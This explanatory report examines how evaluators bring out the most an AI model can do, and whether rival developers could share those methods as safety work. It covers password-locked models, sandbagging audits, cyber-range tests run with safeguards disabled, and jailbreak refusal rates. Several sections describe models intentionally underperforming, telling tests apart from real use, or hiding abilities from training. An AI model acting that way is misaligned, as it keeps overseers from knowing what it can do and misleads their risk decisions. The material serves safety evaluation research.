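# Capability elicitation and capability enhancement: can rival AI developers share evaluation methods as safety work?

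## Why evaluators look for the most a model can do

Capability elicitation is the attempt to find out the most a trained AI model can do. Evaluators write better instructions for the model, give it tools, let it make several attempts or train it a little further, and see how much its results improve. Safety testers want to know whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by breaking into a company's computers or developing a biological weapon. They depend on elicitation because a casual test can miss abilities that a determined user would find. AI companies use many of the same techniques to improve the products they sell.

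### How developers build and run a model

A general-purpose AI model can write text, produce computer code and answer scientific questions, among other things. It is built on a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of such a model into stages. In the first large training run, called pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for a particular task.

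Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. It includes fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as X-ray images. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model receives positive feedback for good outputs and negative feedback for bad ones. The feedback may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from checking whether the answer is correct.

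Once training ends, a model's weights stay fixed, but the same weights can perform very differently depending on the prompt, tools, scaffold and inference compute. A prompt is the text a user gives the model, such as "Find the flaw in this program, and go through it line by line." A tool is something outside the model that it can operate, such as a terminal, where programmers type commands to a computer. A scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and lets it act in many steps. A simple scaffold might pass the error message from a failed command back to the model and ask it to try again. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a task, and a model that writes thirty pages of reasoning before answering uses far more of it than one that replies at once. An evaluator can also fine-tune the model before the test, which means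 training it further, for example on several hundred solved hacking exercises.

Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements in AI have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when models run, whereas earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more data.

### From a test result to a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a paper that set out the idea, pairs it with an "alignment evaluation", which tests how inclined a model is to use its abilities for harm. A well-behaved model may still have skills that an attacker wants. The threats considered by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, include a thief who steals a model's weights and then prompts or fine-tunes it for harmful work.

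Developers use documents called safety frameworks to set out in advance what they will do with evaluation results. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability that trigger precautions. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a Claude model if the model's abilities were sufficiently far from the thresholds. Anthropic could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold if it had first put stricter safeguards in place and carried out a follow-up assessment.

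OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses two capability levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High model as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. A model rated High for hacking skills needs security controls and, before outside release, safeguards against misuse, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 commentary.

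The frameworks keep changing. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The company substantially revised the policy in February 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. Much of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) covers risk reports and their review by outsiders. GovAI also says such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

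A threshold is only a written description, however, so someone has to turn it into a test that a model passes or fails. The details of that test can determine the result, but the April 2025 commentary notes that OpenAI's framework does not discuss them for its capability tests.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

Suppose a developer has 100 hacking exercises, and its framework requires extra safeguards before release for any model that can solve half of them. An evaluator gives a new model each exercise with only a basic prompt, and it solves 20. A colleague then gives the same model a terminal and lets it retry, and it solves 60. The model's weights haven't changed. If the developer relied on the first result, it would release the model without the safeguards its framework requires.

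The score of 20 might have meant that the model lacked the skill, or that it had the skill but needed a terminal, without which it had to guess what each command would return. Retries alone can account for a gap of this size. If the model has an independent 20% chance on every exercise, it has a 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%, chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. If it always solves the same 20 exercises and never the other 80, retries add nothing. A single pass through the exercises cannot distinguish these cases. An attacker would soon find out which was true, because someone breaking into a network can usually try again and can tell when an attempt has worked.

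The better figure for a release decision is therefore 60, though even that is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A success proves that the model can do the task under the stated conditions, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt or a longer run might have changed the result. Evaluators use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between a model's score on a given test and what it could score with better elicitation.

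The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, treats this gap as a routine hazard. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques for closing it: prompts that break a task into parts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise one another's work. It compares the gains to those from five to twenty times more training compute, and warns that evaluators who skip such techniques may significantly underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could achieve. AISI's own scores can also be too low for this reason. When it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, it allowed 100 million tokens, the word fragments models read and write, and performance was still improving when they ran out. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier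 cyber performance* reports that, in a comparison with models whose weights anyone can download, AISI cautioned that it might slightly underestimate those models because it had not tuned them for the tests.

Evaluators cannot keep improving their setup indefinitely, so they need a stopping point. METR proposed one in 2024, in an example protocol for testing how well models work on their own. Under this protocol, elicitation is adequate if another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks. The evaluators tune their prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning on one set of tasks and measure the model on another, so that a high score reflects general skill rather than familiarity with the questions. The computing budget for each task should be at least twice the cost of paying a person to do it.

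METR's scoring rule makes it possible to see how much depends on this effort. The protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person: level 0 covers one to four minutes, and each further level covers times four times as long. The evaluator adds up the model's average success rates across the levels to get a total L, and converts it to a time horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

A model that solved everything in levels 0, 1 and 2, and nothing harder, would have L = 3 and a horizon of 64 minutes. In one of METR's illustrations, the success rates are 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% for the first five levels and zero above them, which gives a total of about 3.3 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. If the evaluators had forgotten to supply a tool, and the model had therefore solved only 10% of the tasks that take a person one to four hours, instead of half, the total would drop to 2.94 and the horizon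 to just under an hour. The missing tool would have put the model below one hour, which METR offered as a very conservative threshold under which it thought a substantial risk of catastrophe unlikely.

A model's behavior during testing can also lead evaluators to underestimate what it can do, even when the test setup is sound. Bengio and colleagues note that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and OpenAI is developing evaluations for problems including "sandbagging", in which a model intentionally underperforms.

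How much effort is enough also depends on whom the evaluator has in mind, because the most a model can do depends on the means of whoever is using it. AISI points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A state agency could build an elaborate scaffold that a lone amateur may never build. METR adds that a developer who plans to publish a model's weights must allow for the fine-tuning that others might do later.

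### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models first because they hold the weights and can start before anyone else has access. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI announced that its preliminary evaluations could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

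Outside the companies, non-profits such as METR design and run evaluations, and governments have set up institutes such as AISI, a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Some evaluators are commercial, such as the security company Irregular. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in every simulated network attack and every exercise in finding and exploiting software flaws. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had averaged 94% on the network attacks and 85% on the software flaws. The two models scored almost the same on evading detection, at 52% and 51%.

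How much an outside evaluator can learn about a model depends on which safeguards the developer lets it switch off. Commercial models come with safeguards that refuse or block dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around such safeguards to get help with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, so a test with the safeguards on would mostly measure the safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute, as a trusted testing partner, can disable developers' filters and does so to assess a model's maximum capability.

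### A test with the safeguards off

AISI published the most striking recent result of this kind on 1 December 2026. It came from a cyber range, which AISI describes as a simulated network, built by experts, on which a model attempts a complete attack without human help. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the institute's simulation of a small and weakly defended company network. The new range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses, no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, writes Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, who also gives these figures:

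| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold.

The models were tested with their cyber safeguards disabled to find the most they could do. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report, warns that the results therefore do not reflect what the models do in public use. The range also had no security team watching for intruders, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. Both made the task easier than a real attack would be. Results also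 depend on the target. Irregular had found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while in AISI's test the same model got through a hardened network every time it finished a run. These findings are compatible because the two evaluators attacked different systems, but a regulator who had read only one of them would have a rather different picture of the model from one who had read only the other.

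Customers for these models want many of the same abilities that the evaluators were measuring. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's product announcement, calls the model the best to date for software engineering and quotes a legal-technology company on its skill in complex legal work. A scaffold that keeps a model on course through a two-day network attack could plausibly do the same for two days of programming. AISI wants evaluators and developers to build shared elicitation practices, and the leading developers already exchange safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But these developers are also rivals, and competition law limits what they may agree among themselves. Can they share methods for eliciting a model's dangerous abilities as safety work when the same methods would improve their products?

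## What separates eliciting a capability from adding one

In everyday terms, eliciting a capability reveals something a model could already do, while enhancing a model adds something it could not do before. The working definitions overlap. Evaluators elicit a capability for a particular purpose, to find the limit of what a trained model can do, whereas work counts as capability enhancement if its effect is to make an AI system do more, or do it more reliably, for its users. The same piece of work can therefore be both. AISI, for example, designs elicitation experiments to "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities. Developers who want to share elicitation methods with rivals but keep product improvements to themselves would need a clearer distinction.

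*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) gives an informal definition of having a capability. Under this definition, a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the capability itself. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can translate single French words may ask it to answer as a professional translator would, but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. The definition leaves out abilities that only fine-tuning brings out, and failure under any one prompt is only weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

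### Models with a hidden ability

Greenblatt and colleagues got around this difficulty by hiding an ability themselves. They fine-tuned a capable model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the programming experiments, a model with seven billion weights imitated one with about a billion unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers then tried different techniques for restoring the strong answers without the password. Because they knew what score the model got with the password, they could measure how much of the hidden ability each technique recovered.

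One correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long written answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on problems from one subject often unlocked performance in others, even where each subject had its own password. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model improved but often stayed well below its score with the password.

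The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can demonstrate the task but somebody can recognise a right answer. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems in each of 50 rounds, and they trained it on the best 64 attempts. This recovered most of the programming ability but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

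A lock added by fine-tuning might be shallow. In a toy task, small models that learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock, though still not much. Researchers have since built stronger locks with circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on the locked tasks. Prompting still recovered answers to multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, but activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning methods worked.

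In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment as a contest. One team prepared five models, some of them locked, and another team tried to identify the locked ones. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored every locked model, but it also raised the scores of some unlocked ones. One locked model gained well over twice as much from the demonstration as from its password. Researchers usually treat the password score as the most a model can do, as *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) does, but for this model that limit was too low. The demonstration may have taught the model something new, or the password may not have elicited its full capability.

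An ordinary model has no password. If its score rises after fine-tuning, the evaluator has no independent figure to compare with the new score, so they cannot tell how much of the capability was already there. The score before training doesn't settle this, because a low score could mean that the model lacked the capability or that the test failed to elicit it.

### Four criteria and five hard cases

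Evaluators could instead try to draw the line by whether the weights change, how much data or compute the work takes, what the work is for, or whether its result is useful outside the test. The table applies each criterion to five kinds of work that evaluators commonly do or consider.

| Work on the model | Do the weights change? | How much data or compute? | What is the work for? | Useful outside the test? |
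|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug that cut off the instructions | eliciting | eliciting | depends who does it | depends whose code had the bug |
| Removing refusals | adding | eliciting | depends who does it | adding |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | eliciting | eliciting | depends who does it | adding |
| Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples | adding | usually eliciting | depends who does it | depends on the task |
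| Long reinforcement learning | adding | adding by compute, less clear by information | depends who does it | adding |

### Whether the weights change

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This criterion is easy to check, and it gives the right answer for the bug, because a model that never received its full instructions has not shown that it can't follow them.

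Using weight changes as the criterion for a new capability gives the wrong answer for refusals. Removing them usually takes a small amount of fine-tuning, which the criterion counts as adding a capability, but a model that writes a piece of malware when a user phrases the request cleverly could already write it. The criterion is also wrong about the password-locked models that needed a single demonstration. It makes the opposite mistake with the French dictionary, which adds a great deal without changing any weights.

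Step-by-step reasoning is harder to classify as eliciting or adding a capability. When a language model must answer at once, its number of layers limits how many successive computations it can perform. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that writing out intermediate steps first lets the model perform more computations in sequence, and so solve some problems it otherwise couldn't (assuming widely held conjectures about computational difficulty). A prompt that gets the model to write these steps elicits an existing ability if "the model" means the weights plus whatever it writes along the way, but adds one if it means the weights answering at once.

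The same gain can sometimes come with or without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that sampling answers from a base model in a special way, with no further training, matched reinforcement learning on several tests. Under the criterion, that improvement would count as elicitation or enhancement depending on which method the engineer used. But Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried the sampling method on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and found no consistent gain.

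### How much data or compute the work takes

If a model already has an ability, a little training should be enough to bring it out. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this intuition into a measurement. They calculate how surprised the model is by each correct answer just before it trains on it, and add up the surprise in bits. They then subtract what the finished model would score on the same number of new examples:

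EDL = Σ −log₂ pᵢ − n × L

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer to example i, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average surprisal on new examples. The result, the excess description length, estimates how much generally useful information the model learned from its training data.

Suppose two models train on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and both finish at 0.1 bits, or about 93% probability on the right answer. One model reaches 0.1 bits after a single example, so its total loss is 2 + 199 × 0.1 = 21.9 bits. Subtracting the final loss over all 200 questions, 200 × 0.1 = 20 bits, leaves an excess of 1.9 bits. The other model improves steadily over all 200 questions, so its average loss is about 1.05 bits, its total about 210, and its excess about 190. Both models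 have the same scores before and after training, but the second gained about a hundred times as much information from training.

*Bits That Count* applied the measure to several model families and found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. This is probably the most useful of the four criteria for a safety evaluator, because it bears on how easily someone with few resources could elicit the ability.

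The distinction between eliciting and adding a capability is much less useful for classifying methods. Donoway and colleagues report that if a model first learns multiplication in one notation, a related task that would have required teaching needs only elicitation, which takes ten to a hundred times less information. The same few hundred examples could therefore elicit an ability in one company's model and teach it to a rival's, so a developer could hardly label the dataset as elicitation or teaching before sharing it.

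The measured amount also depends on how the developer trains the model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, and brought a model with eight billion weights to 91% on a test of school mathematics. Fine-tuning on demonstrations needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. The reinforcement learning still had to generate and grade many attempts, so a very small update can take a lot of compute. Donoway and colleagues developed excess description length for fine-tuning on examples and leave reinforcement learning to later work, so the measure doesn't yet cover such cases. It also doesn't apply to hand-built scaffolds, because building one may take months of engineering but no training data.

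### Whether post-training is itself elicitation

Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI training, argues in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours the base model already has. Lambert compares a base model to a Formula 1 car. Teams begin the season with a new chassis and engine, then spend the year improving the aerodynamics and other systems, and the best teams gain more from those improvements than from a new chassis. In one project Lambert describes, a new round of post-training raised a model's average score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pre-training unchanged.

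The usual counterargument is that post-training teaches specific skills. The size of some training sets suggests this, with one mathematics set containing as many as 14.3 million examples. Lambert replies that most of the gain came early in such training, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems improved results much more. Lambert accepts that post-training can also teach new skills, and says the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new. If the general view is right, calling a method "elicitation" does not distinguish safety work from product development, because most of what a company does to a base model before selling it would count as elicitation.

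Researchers disagree most about reinforcement learning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before this training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once, with a success rate of about 24% on a single attempt. On these problems, the training had made existing solutions more likely. A customer who asks only once would still find the trained model better, because it is more likely to answer correctly.

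Zhang and colleagues looked for the token choices responsible for such gains. Reinforcement learning had raised a small model's success rate on AIME problems from 10% to 19.3%. The researchers had the original model write each solution, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain, but fixed rules for inserting reflective words such as "Wait" could not reproduce the benefit of the later substitutions. Beyond a change of style, the trained model had learned which choice to make at each point.

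Other results suggest that training can add new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were nearly absent early in training and clearly present by the end. Du and colleagues also found that 2,000 further training steps raised the share of correct answers, ignoring formatting, from 30% to about 41%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model becomes able to solve complex problems as it gets better at their parts. For example, a model that completes each of ten steps half the time will finish the whole chain about once in a thousand attempts, while one that completes each step 95% of the time will finish it about 60% of the time. Solving the whole problem would then be a new ability for practical purposes, even though the model could already complete each step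 some of the time.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that whether training elicits a capability or adds one depends on how close the task is to the edge of what the base model can do. Where the model already succeeds sometimes, training makes it succeed more often, and near the edge, training may unlock new behaviour. Most of the experiments behind this view used small models and mathematics problems, so they can't show how much a leading company's far larger training runs add.

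### What the work is for

A developer might instead define elicitation by purpose, as work a safety team does to measure a risk. This works well for removing refusals, since a company that removes them for a test doesn't want to sell the resulting model. But it would classify the same method differently depending on who used it. If a safety researcher and a product engineer both asked a model to reason step by step, or fixed the same bug, only the researcher would be eliciting. The researcher's improved scaffold could then go into a product a week later, unchanged. This definition would also misclassify long reinforcement learning. If a safety team trained a model for months to see what a hostile state could do with stolen weights, the work would count as elicitation no matter how many skills the model acquired.

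### Whether the result is useful outside the test

Usefulness outside the test is the criterion closest to what rivals care about, because a method that helps only in a test gives nobody a commercial advantage. But it is an unreliable guide to what a model could already do. Taylor and colleagues included noughts and crosses against an opponent that always responded in the same way. After training on one winning game, a model could win again by repeating the moves. The training was useless elsewhere, so the criterion would class it as elicitation, even though it may have revealed no hidden skill at the game. The criterion would also class step-by-step reasoning as enhancement, because it helps with homework, programming and legal research, although it is among the most familiar elicitation techniques.

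The overlap is built into how METR, formerly ARC Evals, sorts the failures that evaluators see. Its example guidelines use three categories:

- Spurious failures have little to do with a model's underlying ability, and a small amount of training, a better scaffold or a bug fix cures them. Truncated instructions and ethical refusals belong here, as does an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of its computing budget left.
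- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept.
- Tradeoffs are easy to fix on one task, but the fix may do harm on another. A model might check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, for example, and telling it to hurry could make it careless elsewhere.

METR adds that the fix for a spurious failure should work on almost any other task. So the failures that provide the least evidence about a model's ability tend to have the most widely useful fixes. For example, reminding a model to check its work before submitting it would improve most products.

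The guidelines also let an evaluator fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Suppose a model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs and fails 15 for spurious reasons, 10 because of tradeoffs and 15 for real reasons. Counting the spurious failures as successes gives a score of 75. METR lets evaluators treat tradeoffs the same way, which would raise the score to 85. Neither adjustment requires writing a scaffold or training set that a competitor could use.

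Counting a refusal as a success can overstate an ability, because a model that refuses at the first step might have failed at the tenth anyway. Evaluators could check this by patching the run and letting it continue, which takes some extra work. Counting refusals this way also replaces only part of elicitation. METR expects evaluators to begin with basic fine-tuning and the best scaffold available, and to try to fix the real failures before the final test. It describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses and had not tested whether the three categories behave as expected.

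### When a failed attempt limits the risk

Evaluators may do all this and find that the model still can't complete a dangerous task. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines whether they can rely on that result. It is by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, two of whose researchers led the password experiments. The paper defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on how well a model might perform a task in actual use. This definition doesn't depend on whether the model already had the ability.

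One kind of bound comes from having a team of testers stand in for the attackers. If the team is at least as capable as the attackers, its failure is reassuring. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more labour and skill than all the likely lone terrorists combined. The same team could not stand in for the whole open-source community working on a published model for years. If the weights stay secure on the developer's servers, evaluators can repeat the test as methods improve. Teaching the model something new is acceptable in this kind of test, so long as an attacker could have taught it too.

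The other kind of bound concerns the model, which might do better in real use than in the test. One option is to prompt a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with all requests. A low score is then reassuring only if the developer has listed the ways the model might underperform, the helpful-only training has removed most of them, and the rest are unlikely. When Redwood published this account, its author thought models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging. If so, prompting would have been sufficient. Taylor and colleagues have since written that leading models already have many of the skills sandbagging requires.

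The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, but the conclusion again depends on several premises. A model that holds back on the test tasks must also hold back on the training tasks, training must penalise it for doing so, and the penalty must remove the behaviour. Any of these can fail. If ten dangerous tasks were split evenly between training and testing, a model that sandbags only on collusion would escape correction when collusion was in the test set. Human graders may not recognise the best work a model can do, and human demonstrations may lead it away from strategies that suit it better. In reinforcement learning, a model could also avoid trying a promising strategy, so training never rewards it.

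The password experiments support the last of those premises, since fine-tuning removed underperformance that researchers had built into the models. Redwood cautions that a model might come to hide an ability by another mechanism that training affects differently. Such experiments can also test elicitation only up to a level of performance that someone has already observed. If a model has an ability that nobody has managed to bring out, researchers have no score to check their methods against.

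## The techniques, their use in products, and how much they add

Evaluators mainly use five techniques to bring out a model's abilities: prompting, tools, scaffolds, generating several answers and choosing one, and fine-tuning. Engineers use the same five to build coding agents, web-browsing assistants and other products. The gains vary widely. In tests from 2026, changing the scaffold raised one model's score on a set of puzzle games from 30% to almost 100%, while nearly doubling the computing budget on a set of programming tasks raised scores by about 0.3 percentage points.

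### Five techniques and the products that use them

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a practice web server and read a hidden file. The evaluator would first improve the prompt. Besides stating the goal, a better prompt would describe the available commands, ask the model to reason step by step before acting, and include a similar solved exercise. Products contain text like this too, though customers rarely see it. A coding agent, which lets a model edit and run a customer's programs, adds its own instructions to each request and reads files in which the customer has described the project. Step-by-step reasoning has also become a product feature, and customers can often choose how much of it they want.

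A prompt cannot include this server's responses to the model's commands, so the evaluator also provides tools. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, a separate program runs it and adds the output to the model's input. The model reads the result and writes the next command. Web-browsing assistants and products that operate a computer for the user work the same way. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra's ability to fill in online forms and update customer records.

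The scaffold runs this exchange and controls what the model sees at each step. A long attack produces more text than the model can process at once, so many scaffolds use compaction, which replaces the older text with a summary. A scaffold can also have one copy of the model plan the attack, another carry it out and a third check the work.

Much of what a developer builds around the model in a coding agent is scaffold. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding agents for *Harness Engineering* (2026), including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They call the program around the model a harness and divide it into seven parts: the main loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety controls, coordination of helper agents, and ways for customers to add features. Claude Code gives its model 43 tools. An evaluator building an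 agent to attack the practice server would need most of these seven parts.

Once the agent works, the evaluator can run it ten times and count the exercise as solved if any run finds the file. Successful runs are easy to identify because only they can produce the file's contents. For a question with no such check, the evaluator might take the most common of the ten answers, or train a second model, called a verifier or reward model, to score them. Google's Deep Think mode offers customers something similar by exploring several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. A coding agent could write several versions of a fix and keep one that passes the customer's tests.

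Fine-tuning is the only one of the five techniques that changes the model's weights. An evaluator would train the model on solved hacking exercises, while a developer turning a base model into a chat assistant trains it on examples of helpful answers. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, so a law firm, for example, can train a model on its own documents.

### Expressing a gain as training compute

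It is hard to compare a technique that adds ten points on a mathematics test with one that adds ten points on a reading test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the number of times more training compute that would have produced the same improvement. The calculation starts with a model trained with an amount of compute C and measures its score with the technique. The next step is to estimate C′, the compute a similar model would need to reach that score without the technique. The gain is then

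CEG = C′ / C

Suppose ten times the training compute adds 10 points on a test. A prompt that adds 7 points is then equivalent to about five times the compute (10^0.7). On another test, where ten times the compute adds only 2 points, the same 7 points would be equivalent to about 3,200 times the compute (10^3.5). A huge figure can therefore mean just that extra training compute does little for the task. This probably explains the largest gain Davidson and colleagues list, more than 3,900 times the compute, from training a model to follow instructions using human examples and preferences. The same training brought no gain on many other language tests.

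These are some of their other estimates:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of the original training compute | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with a few solved examples | over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
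| Tools such as a calculator and a search engine | over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| A scaffold that searches through possible solutions | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
| Generating 100 answers and choosing the best with a verifier | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | unchanged |

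Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running their own experiments, and those results often gave them only a lower limit on the gain. For example, a small model with a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, so they estimated that the tools were equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. They had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative taken together. They also warned that a fivefold gain on one test does not make a model as useful as one trained with five times the compute, because extra training tends to improve performance across many tasks, while a calculator helps only with calculation.

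The low cost of these techniques may matter more than the exact gains. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues put the compute for training GPT-4 at around $50 million, and 0.01% of that is $5,000. Many people who could never train such a model could afford to improve one. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety buffer, under which developers would take precautions before a model reached the level of ability they considered dangerous.

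### METR's 2024 experiment

The figures in the table come from different models and tests, so they can't simply be multiplied to predict what several techniques would do for one model. In 2024, METR tried to measure a combined effect by tracking how much GPT-4 improved as developers and evaluators worked on it. The test had 195 tasks in 12 groups, including repairing a faulty server, building a simple website, solving programming puzzles, and answering hard science questions with the help of the web. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and by that point its performance had levelled off.

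| Agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model with a simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 as OpenAI released it in June 2023, same scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| The same release with all of METR's improvements | 38% ± 6 |

The simple scaffold let the model run commands and Python programs. METR's improved version added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structuring its reasoning. At every step it also generated eight possible actions and took the one a reward model rated highest. METR trained the reward model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

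OpenAI's post-training therefore accounted for most of the improvement. It added about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did in METR's best agent. The 8 points that METR added were not statistically significant on this set of tasks, so they could plausibly be due to chance. Two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model. METR concluded that it is easy to accidentally lower a model's performance through small differences in the prompt or scaffold.

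METR also tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's abilities dramatically once a competent developer has fine-tuned it to work as an agent. The measured gain from post-training may be too high, because METR picked tasks of a difficulty likely to show differences between these agents and spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. METR's own gain of 8 points may be too low, because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through the service OpenAI offered to customers and left out obvious techniques such as training on human demonstrations. The tasks were also not especially dangerous. OpenAI may have done less to optimise its models for dangerous tasks, which would leave more room for easy improvements on them.

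About 25 points of the gain came from OpenAI's work in turning a base model into a usable product. An evaluator who starts with a finished product already benefits from that work, so the part left for rival developers to share is the smaller one. METR expected that part to have substantial room to grow.

### Prompts and fresh starts on long tasks

An experiment in June 2026 suggests that much newer models still leave a lot of performance unused. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write a prompt that would make a smaller model write poems that a hidden judge would like. Opus could get up to a fixed number of sample poems scored, and had to infer the judge's taste from the scores. When the limit was higher, it used more scores but a smaller share of the number allowed.

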